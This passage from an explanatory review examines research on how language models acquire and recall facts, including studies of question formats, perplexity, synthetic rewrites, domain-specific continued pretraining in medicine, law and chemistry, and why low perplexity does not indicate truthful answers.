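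The statement-only model often failed with other forms. It could not give capitals in a list, in a short pair of label and value, after a possessive, or after a statement ending in a colon. The model with earlier practice gave the same capitals accurately in lists and after colons. In an invented example, a model might complete "The capital of Norland is" but fail on "The capital of Norland is:", which only adds a colon. The gap remained when the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) five times lower and trained the models until they had learned the statements about equally well.

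This result suggests that "question-answering ability" is too broad an idea. Practice with one form of request may not help with another, even when the two differ only in style. Large models have been trained on many more forms than either model in this experiment, so they would probably handle a colon correctly, but the same problem could arise with the less common layouts of a specialist field.

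### Low perplexity and wrong answers

The biography models were small and trained from scratch. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, looked for the same problem in Llama-2, which Meta had already pretrained on a large and varied corpus. They continued its pretraining on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, then asked it questions about those films. Most of the facts were new to the model, which had answered few of the questions correctly before this extra training.

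They tracked the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−log P(x) / n)

Here log P(x) is the sum from the training objective and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1, which amounts to having memorized it.

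Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model until its perplexity on the articles reached 1. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered with exactly the expected words.

| Condition | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the articles | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| After training on the articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| After instruction tuning as well | 30.3 | 46.4 |
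| No training on the articles, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The smaller model had learned the articles almost word for word, but it gave fewer than half as many correct answers from memory as it did when it could read the article. The last row shows that the questions were fairly easy for a model that could read the article. Strict scoring can't explain the gap, since it applied to every row. Answer format is also an unlikely cause, because Jiang and colleagues mixed 64 question-and-answer pairs into the training text to keep the models answering in the right format.

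One of their examples shows why ordinary prose is difficult. The article on *Oppenheimer* says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without naming the film in that sentence. A person hardly notices, but the model has to connect the editor to a title that appeared several sentences earlier. A biography that says "she" instead of repeating a name creates the same difficulty.

Accuracy on the questions rose as perplexity fell towards 1, so learning the text better did help. But among models that had all reached a perplexity of 1, more passes through the text or a higher learning rate usually led to more correct answers, up to a point. Perplexity could not distinguish these models because they all predicted the articles equally well. The extra passes and higher learning rates also made the models forget some of what they had learned before.

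Training on questions first helped here too. Jiang and colleagues got their best results by training the models on questions about other films, then on those questions together with the matching articles, and finally on the test articles. The 7-billion-parameter model then correctly answered 48.1% of the questions about the test articles, and the 70-billion-parameter model 62.7%.

The two studies found different effects from tuning that comes last. It barely helped the biography models with one text per person, but it added three to five points for Llama-2. Jiang and colleagues think this is because Llama-2 had already seen questions and answers during pretraining. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that studies of how models acquire knowledge often conflict, and that they use different corpora and models. It describes a 2024 experiment in which a model learned a little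 more of an invented fact each time the fact appeared during pretraining and forgot some of it between appearances. A model may therefore learn a fact only partly, which would make the difference between having a fact and lacking it less clear than the biography experiments suggest.

In a later test on a wider range of natural text, *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, with each document's title at the end. The models then had to answer questions and cite the right title. They could cite a document when repeating its exact words, but rarely did so for a fact they had to paraphrase or piece together from different parts of the document. Putting the title after every sentence or paragraph helped only slightly.

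Huang and colleagues then added synthetic questions and answers that restated the facts in many forms, and the share of correct citations rose by up to 30.2 percentage points. Part of this gain came from direct practice in using the titles. The experiment supports the finding that varied text helps, but it measured citations more than answers, so it doesn't show how much such text helps a model answer questions.

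### The same facts in five styles

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an experiment that gives models the same facts in different genres and compares their answers. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events, such as the launch of AI-run ice-cream carts, and write a fact sheet for each. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents from each sheet: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

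Removing duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents left 3,036 questions. Several Llama and Gemma models were further pretrained on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, then tested with multiple-choice questions.

The experiment doesn't show which style teaches facts best. Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted accuracy during training but did not compare models trained on each style alone. When they left out either the news articles or the blog posts, the models improved about as much as when they trained on all five styles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each event still appeared in the other four styles. The researchers say they did not explore the effect of style "in any depth".

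The clearest difference was between documents and fact sheets, which were orderly lists of names, places, dates and reasons. Models trained on the sheets alone improved least, although they memorised most of them. The training set had only about 66 sheets, so the models saw each one much more often than any document, and each event appeared in only one form. The list style, the repetition or the lack of variety could explain the poor result.

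Another version of the experiment raises doubts about the gains themselves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two thirds of the events and asked it about all of them:

| Questions about | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9 | 45.3 | 13.4 |
| Events left out of training | 30.5 | 43.4 | 12.9 |

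The model improved almost as much on questions about events it had never seen. It could not have learned those facts, so it must have learned something about the kind of answer these questions have. For example, one question asked who discovered a phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper, and "Thomas Bright" was the only option that named a person. The other options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles".

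A flaw in how Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose the wrong answers made "Western and Eastern" an option in nearly a third of the questions. Before training, the model often chose it. About 27% of the questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were ones where it had simply stopped choosing this phrase. Excluding those, the model still learned the answers to 21.0% of the remaining questions about events in its training documents and 19.1% of those about other events.

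Any study that compares genres by multiple choice could have the same problem, as with tutorials and HellaSwag. One way to measure the effect is to ask about events outside the training text, as in this experiment.

### Facts that appear only on forums

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) argue in Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* that web forums are written very differently from a chat with a language model, so a fact that appears only on forums will have a low probability in a pretrained model's chat replies. They conclude that rewriting such facts in the style of a chat reply makes them more accessible to the model.

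In the notation of the genre formula, where g is the kind of text, the claim is that

p(fact | question, g = chat) < p(fact | question, g = forum)

for facts that the model has met only on forums. Unlike a base model that continues a question as a forum page, this model has chosen the right genre, but the fact is still more closely tied to forum text.

Abdin and colleagues offer this as one of several reasons for using synthetic text, but they give no experiment to support it. One could test it directly by taking facts that appear only on forums, rewriting half of them as chat replies, training a model on the result and comparing its answers about the two sets of facts. Abdin and colleagues report that training on questions and answers drawn from books, papers and code can improve benchmark scores far more than training on the original text. But those questions and answers also spell out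 reasoning that may be hard to follow in the original, so the benefit may not come from style.

Synthetic text made up most of Phi-4's training data. After pretraining, Phi-4 scored 3.0 points higher than its predecessor of the same size on MMLU but 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the finished model scored 3.0% and its predecessor scored 7.6%. A lot of text in a suitable style evidently doesn't guarantee better recall of isolated facts. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Phi-4's training text may have contained fewer such facts, so these scores don't settle why it did worse on the last two tests.

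*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* makes the claim more plausible, since even a change in the form of a request could stop a model from giving a fact it has learned. The results for celebrities make the claim less plausible. A model that has learned to attach facts to names or subjects might use a fact from a forum in a chat reply, even if it never saw that fact in a chat. Both effects probably occur, but their relative size in a large model is unknown.

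### Taking documents out of pretraining

Most of these experiments add invented or very recent facts to a model's training text. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead studied facts learned during the ordinary pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They found facts that the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models had just learned, replaced the documents the models might have learned them from, and repeated that stretch of training.

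The first test used simple facts such as capital cities. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in the stretch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", which amounted to 0.5–4.7% of the documents. The model then got fewer of these facts right, but it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. It failed to learn the facts at all only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half. Although this affected 17–44% of the documents, accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

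Only some of the documents that mentioned both names contained enough information to answer the question. The model may also have learned the surviving facts earlier in training, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not change, or it may have combined several documents, none of which gave the answer alone. A model seems to learn a fact only partly from the sentence that states it most directly.

The second test used school and exam questions. Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search to find the 1,000 documents closest to each question and its answer, and replaced them with unrelated ones. The table gives accuracy on only the questions the model had learned in that stretch of training, which is why the scores are so high. Even when no documents were replaced, the scores fall short of 100%, partly because repeating the same training never gave exactly the same model.

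| Test | 1B, original text | 1B, documents replaced | 7B, original text | 7B, documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 89.8 | 48.3 | 80.6 | 50.6 |

Always choosing the most common answer would score 25–28%, so the models kept some of their new ability in every case. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried a search that matches meaning instead of keywords. Replacing the documents it found lowered scores less on all three tests and in both models. This could mean that models benefit most from documents that share a question's wording, or that the second search was worse at finding relevant documents.

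The experiment shows that particular documents affect particular answers in a model trained on natural text. It covers only short stretches near the start of pretraining, and the effect of removing a document early may fade later in training. It also replaces relevant documents with irrelevant ones, so it mostly concerns facts that the model fails to learn. The same method could test genre if someone replaced forum pages with encyclopedia entries that state the same facts.

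### Models that meet a fact in many genres

A very large model has probably seen a common fact, such as the effect of metformin on vitamin B12, in textbooks, leaflets, news and forum posts. These differ in wording and order at least as much as the five biographies that raised accuracy to 96.6%. Because such variety prevents the near-total failure seen in the first biography models, that failure is a poor guide to how a very large model handles common facts.

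Specialist facts often get less coverage. A rare drug interaction may appear in one case report and a few papers that cite it, all in similar prose. Calderon and colleagues found that failures to recall a stored fact disproportionately involved rare facts. This fits the biography experiments, but rare facts are mentioned both less often and in less varied ways, and the result can't establish which matters more. The facts tested also came from Wikipedia, which other websites copy and paraphrase more than most specialist sources.

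Recall also failed more often for reversed questions, such as "Who works for Harrow Biologics?" when the answer is Tessa Marlow Quint. Her biography always gives her name before her employer, so a model that can recall the employer from her name may still be unable to recall her name from the employer. A page listing the company's staff would supply the link in that direction. Different genres often start from different ends of a fact, as a patient leaflet starts from the drug and a diagnostic manual from the symptom, so varying the genre could help with reversed questions more than rewording would.

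Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering recovered some facts that it couldn't recall directly. One possible explanation is that the model's own text supplies some of the words that preceded the fact in training. Asked about Tessa, the model might first write what it has learned about her education and home town, and then complete the familiar sentence about her employer. Calderon and colleagues showed that the extra text helps, but they did not show that it works this way.

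Larger models also seem to handle limited variety better. In the experiment with film articles, the gap between answering from memory and answering with the article in the prompt was 42 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Both gaps are large, and two sizes of a 2023 model aren't enough to predict at what size the gap would close.

The amount of text may matter as much as the size of the model. In the experiment with five styles, invented documents made up 5% of the mixture, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that their share might be 0.0005% or less in a corpus of trillions of tokens. They don't know whether a model would still learn the facts at that rate, or how many more documents it would need. A specialist fact in a real corpus is usually much rarer than that, and any variety in how it is written is spread thinly over months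 of training.

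## Does training on specialist text make a model a better specialist?

Training on specialist text quickly makes a model write more like a specialist, but it adds specialist knowledge much more slowly. These models often get better at sorting and labelling documents in their field, while their scores on exam questions usually change by only a few points. Part of the improvement comes from general examples of following instructions, which developers often mix into the specialist text.

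The usual method is continued pretraining on text from one field. This takes much less compute than training a new model, and it can supply facts that the general corpus barely covered. But research abstracts and court opinions rarely contain a question followed by its answer, so a model trained on them for long enough might get worse at answering questions.

### Medicine, finance and law

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta. They trained one copy on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, another on news about more than 7,000 stocks, and a third on US court opinions. Each copy was trained for 10,000 steps, with 32 passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, or at most about 655 million tokens in total. For the legal copy, that was about 4% of the available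 court opinions.

They then tested the models in three ways. In the prompted tests, they gave the model each question unchanged, sometimes after a few worked examples. In the fine-tuned tests, they first trained the model further on examples of the same task. In the knowledge probe, the model chose the most likely ending for a text that was not worded as a question. The table gives average scores.

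| Test | Model | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Original | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Prompted | After specialist text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 64.2 | 79.9 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuned | After specialist text | 66.5 | 80.9 | 45.4 |
| Knowledge probe | Original | 36.5 | – | 45.0 |
| Knowledge probe | After specialist text | 36.9 | – | 45.6 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models gained knowledge of their fields but became worse at responding to prompts, so they could not reliably use that knowledge in their answers.

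Their abstract says that the training "drastically hurts" question answering, which is too strong for these averages. The prompted score fell by 2.5 points in biomedicine and 1.0 in finance, and it rose by 0.8 in law. Most of the fall in finance came from one test, in which the model judges whether a text is positive or negative about a company or product. "Drastically" fits a few other results better. On general yes/no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 42.6% after the biomedical training, and a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model lost 3.9 points on the biomedical tests.

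The evidence that the models gained knowledge is also weaker than the table suggests. Four of the five biomedical scores measured after fine-tuning changed by less than a point. The average rose because the model got much better at judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing (from 55.4% to 65.6%). The test closest to measuring recall uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, since the other four tests are about text supplied in the prompt. On the exam questions, the prompted score fell from 34.5% to 33.5% and the fine-tuned score rose from 38.5% to 39.0%.

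Scores on the knowledge probes rose by only 0.4 and 0.6 points. In the legal probe, the model had to pick the topic of a contract clause from four options. A model could get better at this by reading a lot of legal prose, without learning the law.

### Was a shortage of questions to blame?

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the prompted scores fell because specialist text is too uniform and contains too few questions with answers. To check, they searched each corpus for sentences that begin with a word like "what" or "why" and end in a question mark, and counted each one together with the sentence after it.

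| Corpus | Tokens in question-and-answer pairs, per million | Change in prompted score |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 490 | – |
| Financial news | 236.8 | −1.0 |
| PubMed abstracts | 22.5 | −2.5 |
| Court opinions | 0.8 | +0.8 |

Finance and biomedicine fit the explanation, but law doesn't. Court opinions contain almost no such pairs, so training on them should have lowered the prompted score most, yet law was the only field in which it rose. Within law, the model got better at identifying unfair terms of service (from 65.8% to 72.0%) and worse at naming the area of law in Supreme Court opinions (from 28.3% to 25.0%). When Cheng and colleagues trained a different model, GPT-J, on the court opinions, its average legal score fell from 35.9 to 35.0, which is still a smaller loss than in biomedicine.

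Three corpora are too few to settle the matter, especially since each field had its own tests. The count is also rough, because it misses questions that begin with "can" or "is" and includes rhetorical questions that the next sentence doesn't answer. Even in general text, question-and-answer pairs make up only about 0.05% of the tokens, so it isn't obvious that training without them for a while would make a model worse. A better test would train several models on the same specialist text with different numbers of questions added.

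### Exercises made from the text

Cheng and colleagues did add questions, though they didn't vary the number systematically. A program searched each document for patterns it could turn into exercises, which it placed after the document. For example, the title became the answer to "What is a summary?", and a sentence containing "due to" became a question about a cause. Other exercises asked for a sentence containing certain technical words, or for the rest of the article. Documents received about two exercises on average.

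The program used no knowledge of the subject, so some exercises were wrong. It treated sentences joined by "However" as contradictory. One biomedical exercise therefore labels two compatible findings from the same abstract "Contradiction": that a peptide works against insulin overall, and that it stimulates protein production in rat fat cells.

Cheng and colleagues also mixed in general instructions, which are instruction-tuning examples on many subjects. They called the resulting models AdaptLLM. The table shows LLaMA-7B's average prompted scores after training on different combinations of text.

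| Further training | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Specialist text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Specialist text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Specialist text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Specialist text with exercises, and general instructions (AdaptLLM) | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

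The exercises raised the score in every field compared with specialist text alone, and AdaptLLM had the best average in each. But in finance and law, general instructions without any specialist text produced most of its gain over the original model, 3.6 of 4.8 points in finance and 3.6 of 4.3 in law.

AdaptLLM averaged 63.4 in finance, slightly higher than the 62.5 of BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained from scratch on financial and general text. AdaptLLM is about a seventh of that size. But LLaMA-7B with general instructions and no further financial text reached 62.2, nearly the same as BloombergGPT, so the comparison with BloombergGPT doesn't by itself show that further financial text helped AdaptLLM.

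The evidence for specialist text is stronger in biomedicine. General instructions alone lowered the score there, and only the full combination raised it by much. But on the medical licensing questions, AdaptLLM scored 33.1%, slightly below the original model's 34.5%, and the 13-billion-parameter version also fell slightly. A chat version of Llama 2 improved on these questions, from 29.1% to 33.4%. On the biomedical knowledge probe, the exercises made no real difference (36.8, against 36.9 for specialist text alone). The exercises seem to have helped mainly with reading and classifying medical text.

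Later developers have replaced the pattern-matching program with a language model. *Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension* (2024), for example, has ChatGPT write questions and answers about each document, then trains a smaller model to write them more cheaply.

### Style comes before facts

Average scores on a set of tasks can't show what a model learns from specialist text. Zhang and Wu (2024) measured this in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* by separating topic, style and facts. They trained GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 to predict up to a million PubMed abstracts, which they call fine-tuning but which amounts to continued pretraining.

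They then had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in several ways, trying to change only one property each time. One version moved the abstract to an unrelated topic such as finance or art. Another swapped its biomedical terms for random ones, which made its facts false. Two more kept the content but put it in a casual style or into rap. The researchers measured how far a model preferred one style to another with a log-likelihood ratio:

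log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ log p(academic version i) − (1/N) Σᵢ log p(casual version i)

where N is the number of abstracts and p is the probability that the model gives to a text. If the ratio rises during training, the model has shifted towards academic style. Replacing the casual versions with the false ones gives a similar measure for facts.

Here is an invented example of how these measures can diverge. The numbers are log-probabilities, so those closer to zero mean a likelier text.

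| Sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term treatment with metformin is associated with reduced levels of vitamin B12. | −40 | −30 |
| Take metformin for years and your B12 can run right down. | −42 | −41 |
| Long-term treatment with metformin is associated with reduced levels of vitamin C. | −43 | −33.2 |

The preference for academic style rises from 2 to 11, while the preference for the true academic sentence over the false one rises only from 3 to 3.2. The false academic sentence was slightly less likely than the true casual one before training, and is more than 2,000 times as likely afterwards. This model has become much better at predicting medical prose but has learned hardly any more about metformin.

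Zhang and Wu found that, as training went on, the models shifted strongly towards biomedical topics and academic style, while their preference for true versions over false ones changed much more slowly. The shifts in topic and style accounted for most of the improvement in predicting PubMed abstracts and most of the decline in predicting ordinary web pages. A fall in perplexity on medical text is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned much medicine.

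The changes in topic and style were largest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned them after training on 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Later in a text, these changes were weaker but kept growing with more training. Changes in factual content were not concentrated at the start, probably because facts can appear anywhere in an abstract.

In the genre formula, the training quickly raises p(g), the probability that a text is an abstract, but it improves p(answer | question, g), the probability of the right answer within that genre, much more slowly. A base model could then answer a medical question with a well-formed abstract that reports the wrong result.

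Zhang and Wu also repeated the training with a method that adjusts only a small number of parameters, in some cases less than 0.1% of the total. Topic and style shifted about as much as when every parameter could change, but models trained on many abstracts learned far fewer facts than they did with full training.

A higher learning rate increased the shift in topic and style, but the models learned no more facts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 46.6% on MMLU at the start and 46.5% after training on a million abstracts at the lowest rate. At a rate about seven times higher, its score fell to 42.1%. Mixing in Wikipedia text reduced the shift in topic and style only modestly.

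The models learned some medicine. After training on a million abstracts, the same Llama 2 model's average accuracy on six medical and biological subjects in MMLU rose from 47.1% to 48.7%. Accuracy had barely changed after the first thousand abstracts (47.3%), although the model had already begun to adopt their style.

Some of the false versions used to measure factual knowledge are absurd, which weakens the measurement. In one, a study of kidney transplant patients and a Covid vaccine became a study of people with transplanted brains and an HIV vaccine. A general model may already assign such text a low probability, leaving little for specialist training to add. Subtler errors, such as a wrong dose, might have produced different results. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate when a technical term belongs to both, and that results from less than a billion tokens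 of training may not hold for much longer training.

They found the same order of learning with court opinions and with Amazon reviews of car products. The shift in style was smaller for the reviews, whose writers vary more and write more casually.

### Models trained only on science

Meta's Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific work, is the usual example of scientific style without reliable content. Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring the Benefits of Domain-Pretraining of Generative Large Language Models for Chemistry* that it achieved the best results of its time on several scientific tasks but was withdrawn after technical and ethical problems. The withdrawal shows that good results on scientific tasks were not enough to make a model fit for public use, though it isn't evidence of how often Galactica was wrong.

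Acharya and colleagues trained models from scratch on 53 million abstracts (about 10 billion tokens), with an emphasis on chemistry. They used the designs of two general models, GPT-2 XL and BLOOM-3B, and compared each new model with the original. The table shows the percentage of MMLU chemistry questions each model answered correctly with zero and three worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%.

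| Model | High school, none | High school, three | College, none | College, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18 | 20 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-2 design, trained on abstracts | 27 | 27 | 31 | 36 |
| BLOOM-3B | 23 | 23 | 23 | 28 |
| BLOOM design, trained on abstracts | 21 | 25 | 26 | 35 |

Acharya and colleagues write that both of their models beat the originals in every setting, but in their own figures the BLOOM version scored lower than the original on high school questions when given no examples. GPT-2 XL's score in high school chemistry rose from 18% to 27%, but it started well below chance, so the gain mostly brought it up to the level of guessing.

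The college questions are better evidence for specialist training. With three examples, both models trained on abstracts scored about ten points above chance, while the general models scored 25% and 28%. Research abstracts may simply be closer in subject to a college exam than to a high school one. But even the best model got nearly two thirds of the college questions wrong.

Fine-tuning on a particular task could make up for much of the difference between general and specialist models. Acharya and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on five chemistry tasks, such as finding the chemical names in a text and writing the formula of a molecule. When the models had to state which types of chemical name a text contained, the specialist GPT-2 model scored 0.816 out of 1, the two general models scored 0.787 and 0.813, and the specialist BLOOM model scored only 0.433. The BLOOM models sometimes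 gave an empty answer, and Acharya and colleagues did not establish why.

### Larger gains in law

Some of the most favourable results come from law. In *TransformLLM*, Arbel, Refael and Lindenbaum (2024) continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B on about 500 million tokens of legal text, which other language models had first turned into reading exercises. The training also included about 510 million tokens of conversations, instructions, computer code and reasoning problems. In the table, the first three tests are MMLU subjects, and in the others the model classifies or completes legal documents. Saul-7B is another legal model built on Mistral-7B, trained on at least 30 times as much data.

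| Test | Mistral-7B | Saul-7B | Mistral-Legal-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | 73.6 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Jurisprudence | 69.4 | 63.0 | 71.2 |
| Professional law | 41.2 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| Topic of a contract clause | 50.6 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Completing a court opinion | 56.3 | 65.8 | 77.8 |
| Unfair terms of service | 36.6 | 80.3 | 80.6 |

The new model beat the original on every test, but by much more on documents than in most exam subjects. Saul-7B did worse than the original in international law and jurisprudence despite its much larger training set, so more legal text does not by itself make a model better in every area of law.

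Arbel and colleagues suggest that the MMLU gains were smaller because the original models' developers had already optimised for that benchmark. The general material in their training could be another reason. The researchers had rewritten the document tests as instructions with a list of options, a format that suits tuned models better than base models like Mistral-7B. After similar training, Phi-2, a smaller model, went from 14.3% to 60.3% at naming the topic of a contract clause. So large a gain probably didn't come only from learning about contracts.

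Cheng and colleagues found that general instructions alone produced most of their gain in law. Arbel and colleagues did not test general material alone, so their results don't show how much the legal text contributed. They report that their models became much better at working with legal documents, but warn that the models may still give inaccurate information about particular cases and laws. They recommend pairing the models with a system that looks these up.

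### Formal and informal text

The legal and medical experiments did not separate the genres within each field's text. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) compared genres within one body of text while keeping the amount of text fixed. It studied Québec French, a regional variety rather than a specialist domain, so its results apply to law or medicine only by analogy.

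Researchers continued pretraining nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens at a time. The formal text came from literature, encyclopedia entries and news, and the informal text came from forums, social media, online comments and transcribed speech. The researchers then gave the models 4,633 Québec expressions, each with ten possible meanings.

Informal text made eight of the nine models worse at choosing the right meaning and lowered the average score of all nine by 4.0 points. This is surprising, because one might expect people to use regional expressions most freely in casual conversation. Formal text raised the average by 1.2 points, mostly because of one model, CroissantLLM. The comprehension test asks yes/no questions about a passage in standard French.

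| Further training of CroissantLLM | Québec expressions | Comprehension | Perplexity on Québec text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 56.2 | 17.2 |
| Formal text only | 35.7 | 37.7 | 15.6 |
| Informal text only | 28.2 | 38.9 | 23.2 |
| All sources | 33.7 | 40.5 | 15.9 |
| All sources except the encyclopedia | 33.8 | 40.3 | 16.3 |
| All sources except literature | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.5 |

Literature accounts for most of the gain. Leaving it out lowered the score on expressions almost to where it started, while leaving out the encyclopedia, the largest source, changed nothing. Khan and colleagues suggest that the books, which are old enough to be in the public domain, contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. If so, the formal text helped because of its content, and its formality mattered little. Doubling a half-formal, half-informal mixture to 60 million tokens raised the score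 by only 0.1 points.

A medical corpus could have the same problem. Adding millions of abstracts may not help a model answer a question whose answer appears mainly in drug leaflets.

The model without literature had the best perplexity and nearly the worst score on expressions. Khan and colleagues conclude that perplexity is an unreliable sign of what a model has learned, which agrees with Zhang and Wu's result. But they also say the model's perplexity was low because leaving out the books made the test text simpler. The perplexities in the table may therefore have been measured on different texts, which would make them weaker evidence for the conclusion than they seem.

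The fall in comprehension is also hard to interpret. The scores are macro-F1, a measure that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight. If 60% of the correct answers were "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would score 37.5, close to the 37.7 after formal training. The model may therefore have started giving nearly every question the same answer without getting worse at reading. The test also had only 178 questions. When ordinary French made up half of the training text, the comprehension score recovered to 50.1 and the score on Québec expressions stayed at 33.7.

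The two strongest of the nine models gained nothing from the extra training. After training on formal text, Qwen2.5 14B's score on expressions fell from 39.1, the highest starting score, to 36.9, and Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 35.9 to 34.5. CroissantLLM, by contrast, had started with the lowest score. Khan and colleagues think that the stronger models already knew many of the expressions, and that 30 million tokens were too few to teach them more. Their training method changes a model only slightly, and they caution that heavier training or more text might still help a strong model.

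## How can a fluent answer be told from a reliable one?

Nobody can tell from an answer's wording alone whether it is true. Perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is very sensitive to style and does not measure truth. Rewording the question or examining the model's internal activity can expose some wrong answers, but only a comparison with a good source tests whether the answer is true.

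### Perplexity and style

Rewriting a question in another style can change its perplexity a lot. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 questions in four styles. The questions came from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers then measured how well Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, predicted each version.

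| Style | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure? | 8.6 |
| Patient | My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it? | 13.1 |
| Colloquial | ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol | 51.6 |
| Clinical note | Most common etiology R-sided HF? | 62.0 |

The clinical notes have about seven times the perplexity of the textbook versions, although they cover the same facts and contain just as many wrong answers.

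Perplexity is also a poor guide to the accuracy of text that models write themselves. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that limits how much a model can retain from any one training example. The models trained with the limit often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary model got more of its facts right. Across texts on scientific topics, perplexity did not predict accuracy.

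There is also a mathematical reason not to choose a model by perplexity alone. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that it can favour the less accurate of two models, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two possible next tokens. If it is right a share a of the time and always gives its choice a probability of c, then

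perplexity = exp(−[a ln c + (1 − a) ln(1 − c)])

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its choices a probability of 0.80 has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85% of the time but gives its choices 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01. The second model makes fewer mistakes, but each one costs it far more. (These numbers are invented.)

Veličković and colleagues prove that if a model of the usual design predicts a text accurately and confidently, there must be another text with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong. The proof doesn't show how often such texts occur in practice.

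### A model of Victorian prose

Perplexity can be a poor measure of a model's knowledge, as TimeCapsule shows. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes this 1.2-billion-parameter model, which was trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. Its perplexity on held-out Victorian prose was 37.59, compared with 68.83 for GPT-2 (lower is better). Mistral-7B, a larger modern model with no special training on the period, scored 16.50.

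The first two figures suggest that training on Victorian text helped TimeCapsule predict Victorian text. The third shows that a model can predict such text even better after much broader training. Grigorian and Yaghoobian treat perplexity as a measure of linguistic fit, and note that Mistral's low score doesn't make it historically authentic, since it also contains much later knowledge.

The scores are hard to compare, even as measures of fit. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against comparing perplexities directly between models because they depend strongly on training data. Mistral may have trained on some of the test books, which are out of copyright and came from a public website.

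The models also divide text into tokens differently. TimeCapsule's vocabulary splits Victorian English into roughly 8–10% fewer tokens than modern vocabularies, so each token is harder to predict on average, which raises perplexity. Grigorian and Yaghoobian describe no correction for this. If TimeCapsule uses 10% fewer tokens than Mistral, its perplexity per Mistral token would be about 37.59^0.9 ≈ 26. This is still well above Mistral's 16.50, so the difference in vocabulary probably explains only part of the gap.

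None of these figures measures whether a model's historical facts are correct. The closest thing to a test of this was a set of prompts about modern inventions. For "computer", TimeCapsule produced a description of an enlarged right lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a chain of associations from calculation to life-insurance statistics to disease. But in 1875 "computer" already meant a person who did calculations. The model may have defaulted to the prose of medical books, which make up 7.4% of its documents.

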